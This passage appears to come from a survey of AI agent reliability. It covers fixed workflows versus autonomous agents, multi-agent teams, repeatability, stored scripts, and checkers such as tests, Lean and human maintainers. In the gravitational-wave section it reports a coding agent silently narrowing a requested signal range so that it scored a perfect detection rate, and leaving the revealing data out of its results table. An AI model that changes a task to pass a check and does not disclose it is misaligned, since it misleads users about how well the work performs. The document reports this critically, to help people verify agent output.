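The widest permission allows everything the narrower ones do, so a perfect reviewer could never do worse with it. If a reviewer does do worse, the cause is how it uses the extra freedom.

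In one task, the agent had to read student records and pick out certain students in at most 100 tool calls. The original program read the records one at a time and ran out of calls. Editing a single file path wouldn't have fixed that. In one trial, after 26 calls, a reviewer who could replace the program switched to reading files in batches, and the task finished two calls later.

In another task, the agent had to sort files into folders by date, and a fast reviewer kept rewriting programs that would have worked. When the researchers let each of the 71 rewrites from one failed run continue without further rewriting, 49 reached the goal. In a second failed run, 46 of 62 did. Allowing only one rewrite made results slightly worse overall, since the second rewrite sometimes repaired the first. Among the runs with any rewrites, successes fell from 5 to 4 out of 10 with the fast reviewer and from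 9 to 7 out of 13 with the reasoning reviewer.

These differences are too small to support a general rule that reasoning makes revision safe. The fast reviewer's worst result, 10 tasks, came from a setup that forced it to call a tool in every reply. Under the same settings as the reasoning reviewer, it left the total unchanged at 13. On a larger set of 585 tasks using simulated phone and computer apps, permission to replace the program raised the total only from 414 to 416.

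Revision can also make the model write far more text. On 87 simulated household tasks, the unrevised programs solved 85 and the reasoning reviewer with full permission solved all 87, but with the reviewer the model wrote about 30 times as much.

An agent can also make a full plan and change it only when something goes wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested this approach on questions that require looking up facts in databases and documents. The approach was as accurate as planning one step at a time and used a third to a half as many tokens. In the Carnegie Mellon study, agents that couldn't revise their plans averaged 49%, while step-by-step agents averaged 56%. The tasks were different, but together the results suggest that an agent often needs to be able to change its plan and much less often needs to reconsider it after every action.

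### Coding agents and stronger models

A fixed pipeline called *Agentless* (2024) beat the open-source coding agents of its time, even though programming seems well suited to an agent with wide freedom, since a programmer often can't tell what needs changing before reading the code. *Agentless* always found the relevant code, wrote a fix and then checked it, and the model never decided what to do next. The system solved 32% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set than SWE-bench Verified, at $0.70 per problem.

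Models have since become much better at choosing their own steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results for several scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% for SWE-agent, which let the model choose its steps, to 53.6%, with Agentless in between. Mini-SWE-agent is only about 100 lines of Python that give the model a command line and leave the rest to the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 76.8%, close to the 77.6% scored by the far more elaborate OpenHands.

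This is strong evidence that a capable model doesn't need a fixed pipeline for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that a pipeline would do worse, because both Opus 4.5 scores come from agents that choose their own steps. A fair test would run an updated Agentless on the same model. Tools also complicate the comparison. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of SWE-agent with additional tools scored 49.0%, a gain of 15 points, while the model still did the planning.

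*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that when two coding agents differ in both model and scaffold, nobody can tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference in behavior. It treats who controls the loop as the most basic distinction between scaffolds. The user controls it in Aider, the scaffold's own code does in AutoCodeRover, and the model does in OpenHands.

More recent tests hold the model constant, but they mostly compare tools rather than degrees of planning freedom. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The scaffold made almost no difference to the accuracy of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per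 solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reached a compatible result by analyzing 35 SWE-bench runs that combined ten models with ten scaffolds. The scaffold alone had no significant effect, but the pairing of model and scaffold had a large one. A company that finds the best scaffold for one model should therefore test scaffolds again when it changes models.

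Newer coding agents can still lose to a fixed procedure when the job is routine. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, studied this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They built a specialist workflow to turn a diagram of a business process into a working software agent that follows it, then compared the workflow with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, using the same underlying model. Each system had to produce ten working agents for each of ten processes.

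Cline and the specialist each needed 117 attempts to produce 100 working agents, while Roo needed 137. But the specialist's agents scored 9 to 20 percentage points higher on calling exactly the right tools, and their scores varied about 27% less from one build to the next than Cline's and 40% less than Roo's. Generating them also took over 95% fewer tokens.

This is one of the few comparisons that measure variation between repeated attempts, and the fixed procedure did better on that measure. However, the researchers designed the ten processes themselves and included only those where the diagram and inputs determine the correct path. The agents that their workflow built could also choose their own steps. The researchers preferred this design because a real customer may correct an earlier answer or change a request halfway through.

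### Handing work to other agents

An agent that can delegate has even more freedom to plan, because it decides who does each step as well as what the steps are. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and software combines their answers without comparing them. A centralized team has a lead agent that divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents talk to each other. The single agent got proportionally more steps than each team member, so that a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

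| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change in success rate, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

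The last column gives relative changes, so the 81% gain in financial analysis means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

Several agents can work on the financial tasks at the same time. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks require making an object from materials in a set order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another, although every agent could already see it, and the crafting to a third. The extra messages used up steps without saving any work.

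Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results fit this only loosely. On command-line tasks, a single agent was well below that threshold, but the centralized team still did 19% worse. On office tasks, a single agent was well above it, and the decentralized team did 6% better. Whether the work can be split up seems a more useful guide. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning were almost equally complex by the researchers' measure, yet teams helped on one and hurt on the other. The smaller differences in software and command-line work don't mean much, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks per set.

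The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and are not failure rates. Teams failed tasks roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

The researchers assigned the teams, so their results show when delegation helps but not whether an agent can tell when to delegate. An agent that could recognize work that can be divided might delegate the finance tasks, gaining from teamwork there, and still do the Minecraft planning alone. An agent that delegated out of habit would do worse if it were allowed to choose.

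Most teams did no better than a single agent in a broader comparison of mostly shorter problems. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six team designs and a single agent on ten sets of questions, three times each, all with GPT-4.1. The single agent averaged 76.7%. One team design, EvoAgent, beat it in all three runs, averaging 79.7% with 27% more tokens. The other five did worse than the single agent in every run.

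One of those five, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. The researchers compared its first and final answers on 371 math problems and found that discussion had corrected six wrong answers but made 36 right ones wrong. However, ChatEval was by far the best at following detailed formatting instructions, scoring 85.3% compared with the single agent's 63.1%. On the harder GAIA questions, another team, Jarvis, replaced EvoAgent in first place, although Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

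Larger teams also bring diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building an application and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. However, low token use does not mean the software was good.

### Which jobs suit which design

A fixed workflow is better when nearly every case needs the same steps, especially if there are many cases. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an ordinary script with an AI agent for producing reports from a healthcare web portal. They were equally reliable as long as the portal stayed the same, but the script was more predictable from run to run and cost about 3 cents per report, compared with about 19 cents for the agent. The researchers expect agents to be more useful when an organization uses many different portals or ones that keep changing,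 but they didn't fully test this.

When requests vary, an agent, or at least a system that can choose among several workflows, has an advantage over a fixed workflow. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on a mixture of programming, math and reading questions. One system that settled on a single workflow got 90% of the programming questions right but none of the math or reading questions. The paper's own system, which writes a new workflow for each question, got 89.6% right overall, compared with 71.5% for the best competitor.

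That lead probably overstates the benefit of planning each question separately. In the published method, each workflow is graded on the same question it was planned for, and the model is told when it fails and can try again, for up to five rounds. A shop can't do that with a refund, because it has no known correct answer to grade against. But the basic problem with a single workflow is real, and it gets worse as requests become more varied.

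An agent has an advantage over a fixed workflow when the next step depends on what it has just learned, as when talking with a customer or debugging software. Its model must be good enough to use the tools and detect when a plan has failed, and it needs enough time to recover. Any step that could do permanent damage if done wrong should be hard-coded, even when the rest of the job is open-ended. Delegation makes sense when parts of the job can be done in parallel.

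Many jobs contain both kinds of work. The refund desk, for example, has a fixed identity check but an open choice of remedy. The healthcare researchers combined the two designs in their agent, using ordinary code to filter records, extract data and catch duplicates.

A shop that doesn't know how varied its work is can run an agent several times on a sample of old requests, using a copy of the database, and compare the successful runs. If nearly all of them handle exchanges with the same steps, a programmer or a model can write those steps as a fixed workflow. The agent can keep handling requests whose successful runs differ. Before switching, the shop should compare the workflow with the agent on both pass^k and average accuracy.

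## How can an autonomous agent be made more repeatable?

An agent may handle the same request differently from day to day because its model picks words at random, because the request can mean more than one thing, or because the agent tries a new plan each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for each cause in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They ran each of the 361 desktop computer tasks in OSWorld, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet or changing a system setting, three times under each condition. In a separate test with ten runs per task, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

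### Removing randomness

Stopping a model from choosing words at random can help, but it doesn't always. Researchers tested this on three small models by setting the temperature to zero and removing the rounding differences caused by batching. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

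Even then, outcomes varied between runs. OpenCUA solved an average of 25.9% of tasks per run, but only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer rather than the model.

The researchers also had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then follow it in every run. OpenCUA did better than it had with ordinary random choices, but the other two models hardly improved. If a plan written before any attempt at the task is wrong, reusing it repeats the mistake in every run.

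Stronger models are also sensitive to changes on the screen that don't affect how to do the tasks. When the researchers varied the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, dock position and time zone between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Clearer instructions

One task reads "Make Times New Roman the default Font." This could mean the default for the open document or for every new document. The GPT-5 agent changed the open document, but the grader checked the program-wide setting. Another task asks for a "note" on a slide. Kimi K2.5 added a comment, but the grader checked for speaker notes. An agent that switches between two reasonable readings of a request will get inconsistent results, however carefully it works.

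To measure how much this matters, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to include whatever the grader checked, without giving away the method. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five made it trivial. Separately, they kept the original instructions and let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others got an explanation from a language model playing the user.

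The share of tasks solved in all three runs was:

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, no explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with clearer instructions and one attempt than with up to five unexplained retries. Kimi gained much more from retries, so unclear wording was probably not its main problem.

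Some of the improvement comes from fitting the instructions to the test. In one task, the user asks for five addresses, but a faulty grader accepts only three, so the rewritten instruction asks for three. This helps the agent pass the test without helping the user. The explanations were also unusually good because the simulated user knew what the grader was checking.

Still, the remedy makes sense for real work. An agent asked to "refund the water bottle" may refund the shipping charge too in some runs and not in others, because the request doesn't specify which is right. One sentence in the shop's policy would settle this. The shop can find such gaps by running old requests several times and reading the ones whose outcomes differ.

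### Reusing a plan that worked

The researchers next tested whether agents could benefit from their own earlier runs. Starting with the clearer instructions, they ran each task several times and had a language model compare the successful runs with the failures. The model wrote a plan for the next runs and a list of things to do and avoid. If every run had succeeded, it gave no advice. After another round of runs, it revised the plan.

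| Model | No plan | Plan from earlier runs | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

These figures are again pass^3. Claude got worse at first, and the researchers suspect that incomplete advice was the cause. Claude often worked by running code, and the comparing model had trouble detecting what the code had changed.

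The study tested plans based on experience and plans written in advance on different models, so it does not show which kind works better. The model that compared the runs was also told which ones had succeeded, and the agents used each plan on the same task it came from. The findings therefore apply best to tasks that recur almost exactly and whose results someone can grade.

### From written instructions to checked steps

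An agent can misread a plan in its prompt or skip a step, since the prompt doesn't enforce the plan. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a system that turns written instructions into a program with a language model inside each step.

Their main example is a procedure for referring patients to one of two care programs. A patient goes to complex care if the patient's risk score is high or the patient has recently needed acute care. Suppose a doctor's letter asks for chronic disease care, but the records show that the patient's heart failure recently got worse. An agent reading everything at once may follow the letter and overlook the recent emergency. It may also read the rule as requiring both a high risk score and recent acute care, and turn the patient away from complex care.

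ARTIC first has a language model draft a list of steps. Each step must declare what information it reads and produces. Ordinary software then estimates how hard each step would be to follow, based on how many branches it has and how much information the agent must track. In the example, one step calculates the risk score and judges eligibility for both programs, so ARTIC splits it into three.

The step that decides on complex care now receives only the risk score and the record of recent care, not the doctor's letter, so it can't follow the letter. The "or" in the rule is now an explicit branch in the program, so the agent no longer has to remember it.

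The model may have made mistakes in rewriting the procedure, so ARTIC checks the new version in several ways. Ordinary code confirms that each step will have the information it needs, whichever path leads to it. A language model compares small pieces of the program with the original text. ARTIC also generates test patients and has a model work through each case twice, once with the original instructions and once with the new steps. In one case, the two versions gave different results because the referral came from someone who wasn't authorized to make it, and the new steps checked only that a referral existed.

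The finished program calls a model for each step, checks the result before passing it on, and can retry a step that fails.

Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 workflows, including customer service, patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. These are the averages across three models:

| Form of the instructions | Cases resolved |
|---|---|
| Original text | 56% |
| Text rewritten by a model to be clearer | 63% |
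| Program written by a coding agent | 73% |
| ARTIC | 84% |

Just turning the instructions into a program produced more than half of the 28-point gain. On patient referrals, though, the coding agent's program resolved at most 12% of cases, compared with 76% to 88% for ARTIC.

The researchers also ran 25 referral cases ten times each. ARTIC got 18 cases (72%) right in all ten runs, while an agent following the text got four (16%). ARTIC was more accurate on a single run, at about 88% compared with 51%, but it was also more consistent. Its score for getting all ten runs right was about four-fifths of its single-run accuracy, while the text agent's was less than a third.

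This is a large difference, even for 25 cases, but it comes from only one workflow. The models that carried out the steps were also fairly small and cheap, and a leading model might follow the original text more consistently. Translating a procedure is a one-time expense, though, and cost less than $3 on average with the cheapest translating model.

### Learning a workflow from past work

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a workflow from records of past work instead of written instructions. The system finds the most common pattern of tool calls in the records and turns it into a draft workflow. It runs the draft on past requests with known answers, and a model then edits the workflow to fix what went wrong, for example by adding a branch or rewriting a prompt. After up to 30 rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate set of requests.

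The researchers ran the finished workflows ten times on 50 requests in each of four areas: finance, sports, travel and weather. For each request, they divided the standard deviation of the quality scores by their mean. On average, this ratio was 62% lower than for an agent that chose its own steps, and 28% lower than for AFlow, an earlier system that generates workflows without real tool calls.

FlowScout's higher scores contributed to this, because dividing by a larger mean gives a smaller ratio even if the scores vary just as much. Its average quality score was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for the agent and 0.62 for AFlow. The higher average explains only a small part of the difference in the ratio between FlowScout and the agent, but roughly half of the difference between FlowScout and AFlow.

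The steadier results took 22.8 seconds per request, about twice the agent's 11.4. The tasks were short, with at most six tool calls, and the workflows ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than today's.

### Storing a repeated task as a script

A shop that answers the same question every day may not need a model to work out the method each time. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose in *Making Agents More Consistent* that an agent should save the method as a script. A guard, which can be a simple rule or a small model, checks whether the script covers each new request. The reasoning agent handles requests that the script doesn't cover and remains available in case the script has to be withdrawn.

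Weber and Taneja tested how inconsistent agents are without such scripts by asking four models to write database queries for 42 questions, three times each. Depending on the model, the three queries differed on 38% to 74% of the questions.

This makes the agent sound less consistent than it was, because the test counted any difference in the text of the query, and different queries can return the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times for 26 of the 42 questions, but it was correct all three times on about 36. On at least ten questions, its three queries were all correct but not identical. An auditor might still want identical queries, but most users would care only about the answers.

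In a later test, Weber and Taneja paired each of 76 questions with each of six collections of stored scripts, making 456 combinations. The guard chose the same script and filled in the same values on all five repeats of every combination.

Some procedures are worth saving for many people. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents effectively give users improvised prototypes. They propose a shared library in which AI systems design, test and maintain workflows for common requests, such as booking a hotel that a friend recommended. Sharing the cost among many users would allow more testing than a single request could justify. They have not yet built the library or run experiments on it, so the paper gives an economic argument for the approach but no evidence that it works.

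### Different workflows, same result

Agents don't always need to follow the same steps to get the same result. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) had an agent build a genetics workflow 21 times. The workflow had to find where three DNA samples differed from a reference genome. They compared the agent's results with those of a workflow written by hand.

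Nineteen runs produced a usable list of differences, and 18 of those lists matched the reference exactly. Of the other two runs, one stopped partway, probably because of a connection error, and one produced no output.

The workflows varied a lot, with between three and 11 steps, ten different layouts and seven different sequences of operations. The results still matched, probably because established genetics programs did the calculations. The agent only had to connect these programs properly, and there are many valid ways to do that. A test that compared file names or step names would have marked many good runs as failures, so Sochat and Milroy compared the lists of genetic differences instead.

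The one usable run that diverged had added an unrequested quality filter, which removed 230 correct entries, roughly a third of the list. Scientists sometimes want such a filter, so the instructions should specify whether to apply one. A reviewer could also compare the finished workflow with the request and flag any extra step.

The experiment used one model and a well-known task based on a tutorial. Agents may be less consistent when no established program does the difficult part.

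### Repeating the same mistake

In Weber and Taneja's test of 456 combinations, the guard always chose a suitable script or correctly declined, but it filled in a wrong value 51 times. Dates were the largest source of error. One kind of script counted orders placed *before* an end date, so a question about March needed an end date of April 1. The guard supplied March 31 instead, which left out the last day's orders. It made this mistake on all 51 dates of this kind.

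ARTIC's results suggest a similar problem. On warehouse inspections, its program resolved exactly 50% of cases with each of the three models, while one of those models resolved 80% when it read the original text instead. The program was probably making the same wrong decisions whichever model it used.

Repeated runs can't reveal such errors, because every run produces the same result. A shop needs to test the procedure on cases with known answers that weren't used to create it. Weber and Taneja's method checked new scripts only against the records used to create them, which both researchers recognize as a weakness.

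Once a script is in use, they suggest shadow runs, in which the reasoning agent also works through a sample of the script's requests without its answers taking effect. Nobody has measured how many errors this would catch. If a script gets 3% of requests wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if the agent is right 86.5% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 5 was on the database questions, it would make about 13 or 14 errors on that sample, compared with about three by the script. Someone would have to investigate all the disagreements to find the script's errors.

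### Going out of date

A script can also stop working when a system it depends on changes. Suppose the shop's database starts marking finished deliveries as "completed" instead of "delivered". A reasoning agent would probably work out what had happened, but a script that looks for "delivered" would refuse every return. Checking that each step's output is in the right format wouldn't catch the error, because a wrong refusal has the same format as a correct one.

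The shop could detect this by rerunning a few known cases after every software update and watching for sudden changes in the share of refunds refused. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how often the guard accepts requests, since a sharp change may mean that customers are asking for different things. They also recommend regularly testing whether the reasoning agent still works with its current model, instructions and tools. Otherwise, the shop might not learn that this fallback is broken until it needs it.

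Workflows go out of date more slowly if they leave some choices open. FlowScout's workflows fix the general order of steps but let a model pick the specific tool for each one. When Hao and colleagues replaced all the finance tools with similar ones, the workflow kept 86% of its tool-calling accuracy and 92% of its quality score.

### Recognizing new cases

The guard has to detect when a request falls outside what the script can do. A guard that is too strict makes the script safe but useless. Weber and Taneja first tried guards that looked for exact phrases. These rejected all 40 rewordings of questions that the scripts could have answered, so the reasoning agent would have had to handle every one.

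A small language model did much better as a guard, accepting 39 of the 40 rewordings, but it got one of those 39 wrong. When asked about "product-category support tickets", it searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product" and reported zero resolved tickets, when the correct number was 19. The query ran normally, so nothing signaled an error.

Errors were more common on 80 questions designed to be confusing. The guard accepted 50, and 13 of those answers were wrong. Weber and Taneja had also proposed checking whether a script takes the same actions as the reasoning agent, but this check would have missed 11 of the 13 errors. It compares which tools the script uses and what kinds of information it gives them, but not the values. A shop should therefore check the values too, for instance by confirming that a category exists in its database before searching for it.

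Splitting the work between two model calls also raised accuracy, from 88.8% to 95.2%. The first call chose the script, and the second, which was given the details of the chosen script only, filled in the values.

Adding scripts can make an existing guard less safe. With at least 20 scripts, including one that closely resembled the question but couldn't answer it, the guard wrongly accepted 18.8% of questions that it should have passed to the agent. It made no such mistakes with a large collection that had no similar script, or with a small collection that had one. Weber and Taneja's approval process tests each new script individually and never retests the old ones. A shop should retest the whole collection whenever it adds a script, and include questions that no script should accept.

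## How much does reliable autonomy depend on being able to check the result?

The script that counted zero support tickets instead of 19 would have done no harm if something had rejected its answer before anyone used it. An agent that usually fails can still be part of a reliable process if something catches its failures and it can try again. How well this works depends mostly on the checker, which can be any test, proof checker, rule or reviewer that accepts or rejects the agent's output.

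### Try, test and retry

Suppose a programmer has an agent fix bugs and runs each fix through a set of automated tests. If a fix fails, the agent starts over. Let p be the chance that a single try is right, t the chance that the tests accept a right fix, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. On any try, the chance of a right fix that passes is pt, and the chance of a wrong fix that passes is (1 − p)f. Therefore

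share of accepted fixes that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent's fixes are right 30% of the time (p = 0.3), and the tests pass 95% of right fixes (t = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). In 1,000 tries, the agent produces 300 right fixes, of which 285 pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 35 pass. So 285 of the 320 accepted fixes are right, or 89%, even though the agent fails 70% of the time. If f is 0.3 instead, 210 wrong fixes pass, and only 58% of the accepted fixes are right.

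If only accepted fixes are counted, the agent looks more productive with the weaker tests. About half of all tries pass them, while about a third pass the better tests, so the programmer waits for two tries on average instead of three.

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted fix is right = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that the agent's fix is right by t/f, where t is the share of right fixes that pass and f is the share of wrong fixes that pass. This ratio is 19 for the better tests and about 3 for the weaker ones. For 99% of this agent's accepted fixes to be right, the tests could let through only about one in 240 wrong fixes.

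Tests that are too strict mostly slow the agent down. If they reject half of the correct fixes and still accept 5% of the wrong ones, 81% of accepted fixes are correct, but the agent needs more than five tries on average to get one accepted.

### Why more retries can make things worse

Retrying raises the chance that some answer will pass the check, but it doesn't change the share of passing answers that are right. If every bug is equally hard, 89% of accepted fixes are right whether the agent gets one try or a hundred.

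Bugs are not equally hard, though, and this makes retrying riskier. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of fixing half of the bugs and no chance of fixing the other half. Its average is still 30%. With the better tests, the results are:

| Tries allowed per bug | Bugs with an accepted fix | Bugs with a right accepted fix | Accepted fixes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 29% | 89% |
| 3 | 54% | 45% | 84% |
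| 10 | 70% | 48% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 48% | 48% |

The first few retries are worthwhile. After that, almost all the remaining bugs are ones the agent can't fix, and every further try is another chance for a wrong fix to pass the tests. In this example, a fix that passes on the tenth try is almost certainly wrong. A programmer can avoid most of these mistakes by limiting the number of tries and treating repeated failure as a sign that the agent may be unable to fix the bug.

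All of this assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is true of a faulty bug fix that gets deleted but not of a refund sent to the wrong account.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics suits this method unusually well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reportedly solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

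A refund agent with that success rate would be useless, but these were problems that mathematicians had not solved, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. OpenAI put the computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). Even if every failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each result would have taken only about 32 hours of use.

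About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For these papers, f is practically zero, so the accepted proofs are right however often the model fails. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

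That leaves about 400 papers for people to read, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had translated it into code. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

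Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but mathematicians could not have found every error in a single day. If an expert needed two days for each of the 400 papers, reading them all would take 800 working days. An independent group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. When a model can produce papers faster than people can read them, checking becomes most of the work.

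### Code that passes its tests

Automated software tests are much weaker than a proof checker. They run a program on only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass if none of those inputs triggers the error.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 fixes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The fixes addressed 95 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, in the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

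METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI agent had written each fix. It also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

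The tests erred mostly by accepting fixes they should have rejected. When the maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problem reports, they found only one report for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. Other tests are too strict. OpenAI explains in an article on flaws in coding evaluations that a test written to confirm one particular change may reject another correct solution. METR notes that people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests.

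Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Whether these working fixes count as wrong depends on who will use them. A company that needs a bug fixed by tonight might accept them, while a maintainer who has to look after the code for years would not. The distinction also affects how we judge progress. Maintainers accepted hardly more fixes from Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality.

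The maintainers were imperfect checkers too. They rejected about a third of the human fixes, though on average they rated those fixes 90% of the way to being acceptable. Many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code.

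All five models are now more than a year old, so the share of rejected fixes may have changed a lot. Scores from the tests rose about 10 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, which is some evidence that the gap between them was growing. But that difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available at their release. The evidence that the tests accept too many fixes is much stronger than the evidence for any trend.

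### A perfect score with a hidden change

A result can also pass a check because the agent made the task easier. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same written instructions for a simple test of signal detection. Each agent had to add 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated detector noise, search for them and write a paper about the results. A signal counted as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly it stands out, was above 8.

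For a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with ratios between 7 and 50. Claude Code used 8 to 48 instead and didn't mention the change. This excluded signals weaker than the detection threshold, which almost guaranteed that it would detect all 100, and it did. Codex used the full range and detected 99, missing one signal that came out at 7.97.

The instructions required only that the agents detect more than 80% of the signals. Both passed easily, and Claude Code's result looked slightly better. The results table in Claude Code's paper left out the intended strength of each signal, which Codex's table included. Inguglia had written down the correct range, and so could spot the change by comparing that range with the one each agent used.

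Inguglia attributes the difference to two readings of ambiguous instructions, which didn't explain how the range related to the detection threshold. That is fair to Claude Code, but a scientist who relied on the 100% figure would still overestimate how well the search method works.

Silent changes can also be helpful. In the first run, the instructions conflicted with the computer's setup in three places. For instance, they numbered the data files from 1, but the numbering started at 0. Claude Code silently fixed all three problems and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each problem and restarted the affected stage, finishing in 15.9 minutes. Their scientific results were nearly identical.

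The instructions also contained a bad check. They called for fewer than 1,000 templates (the model signals that the search compares with the data), but the low frequency limit they also specified requires far more. Both agents built about 3,400, and rejecting their work for failing that check would have been a mistake. The experiment covers only one procedure and two runs, so it can't establish how often either agent makes silent changes. A user who wants to catch such changes should have the software record the settings it used and compare that record with the instructions, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

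### Can a model check its own work?

A model that reviews its own answer is another checker, with its own t and f. Self-checking works best when an answer is easier to confirm than to find. For example, a model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. It also helps if the check brings in new information. Claude Opus 4.6 could have caught the wrong date in its expense claim by reopening the saved bill.

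Rechecking its work isn't enough if the model misunderstood the task. Opus 4.6 set up Arcturus Digital incorrectly and then checked the result, but the misunderstanding that caused the mistake also made the result look correct.

A second checker can help a lot, as long as it makes different mistakes. With the weaker tests from the start of this section (t = 0.95, f = 0.3), 58% of accepted fixes were right. If a fix must also pass a second check with the same t and f but independent errors, the chance of acceptance falls to 0.95² for a right fix and 0.3² for a wrong one, so the share of accepted fixes that are right rises to 81%. If the second check accepts exactly the same wrong fixes as the tests, the share stays at 58%.

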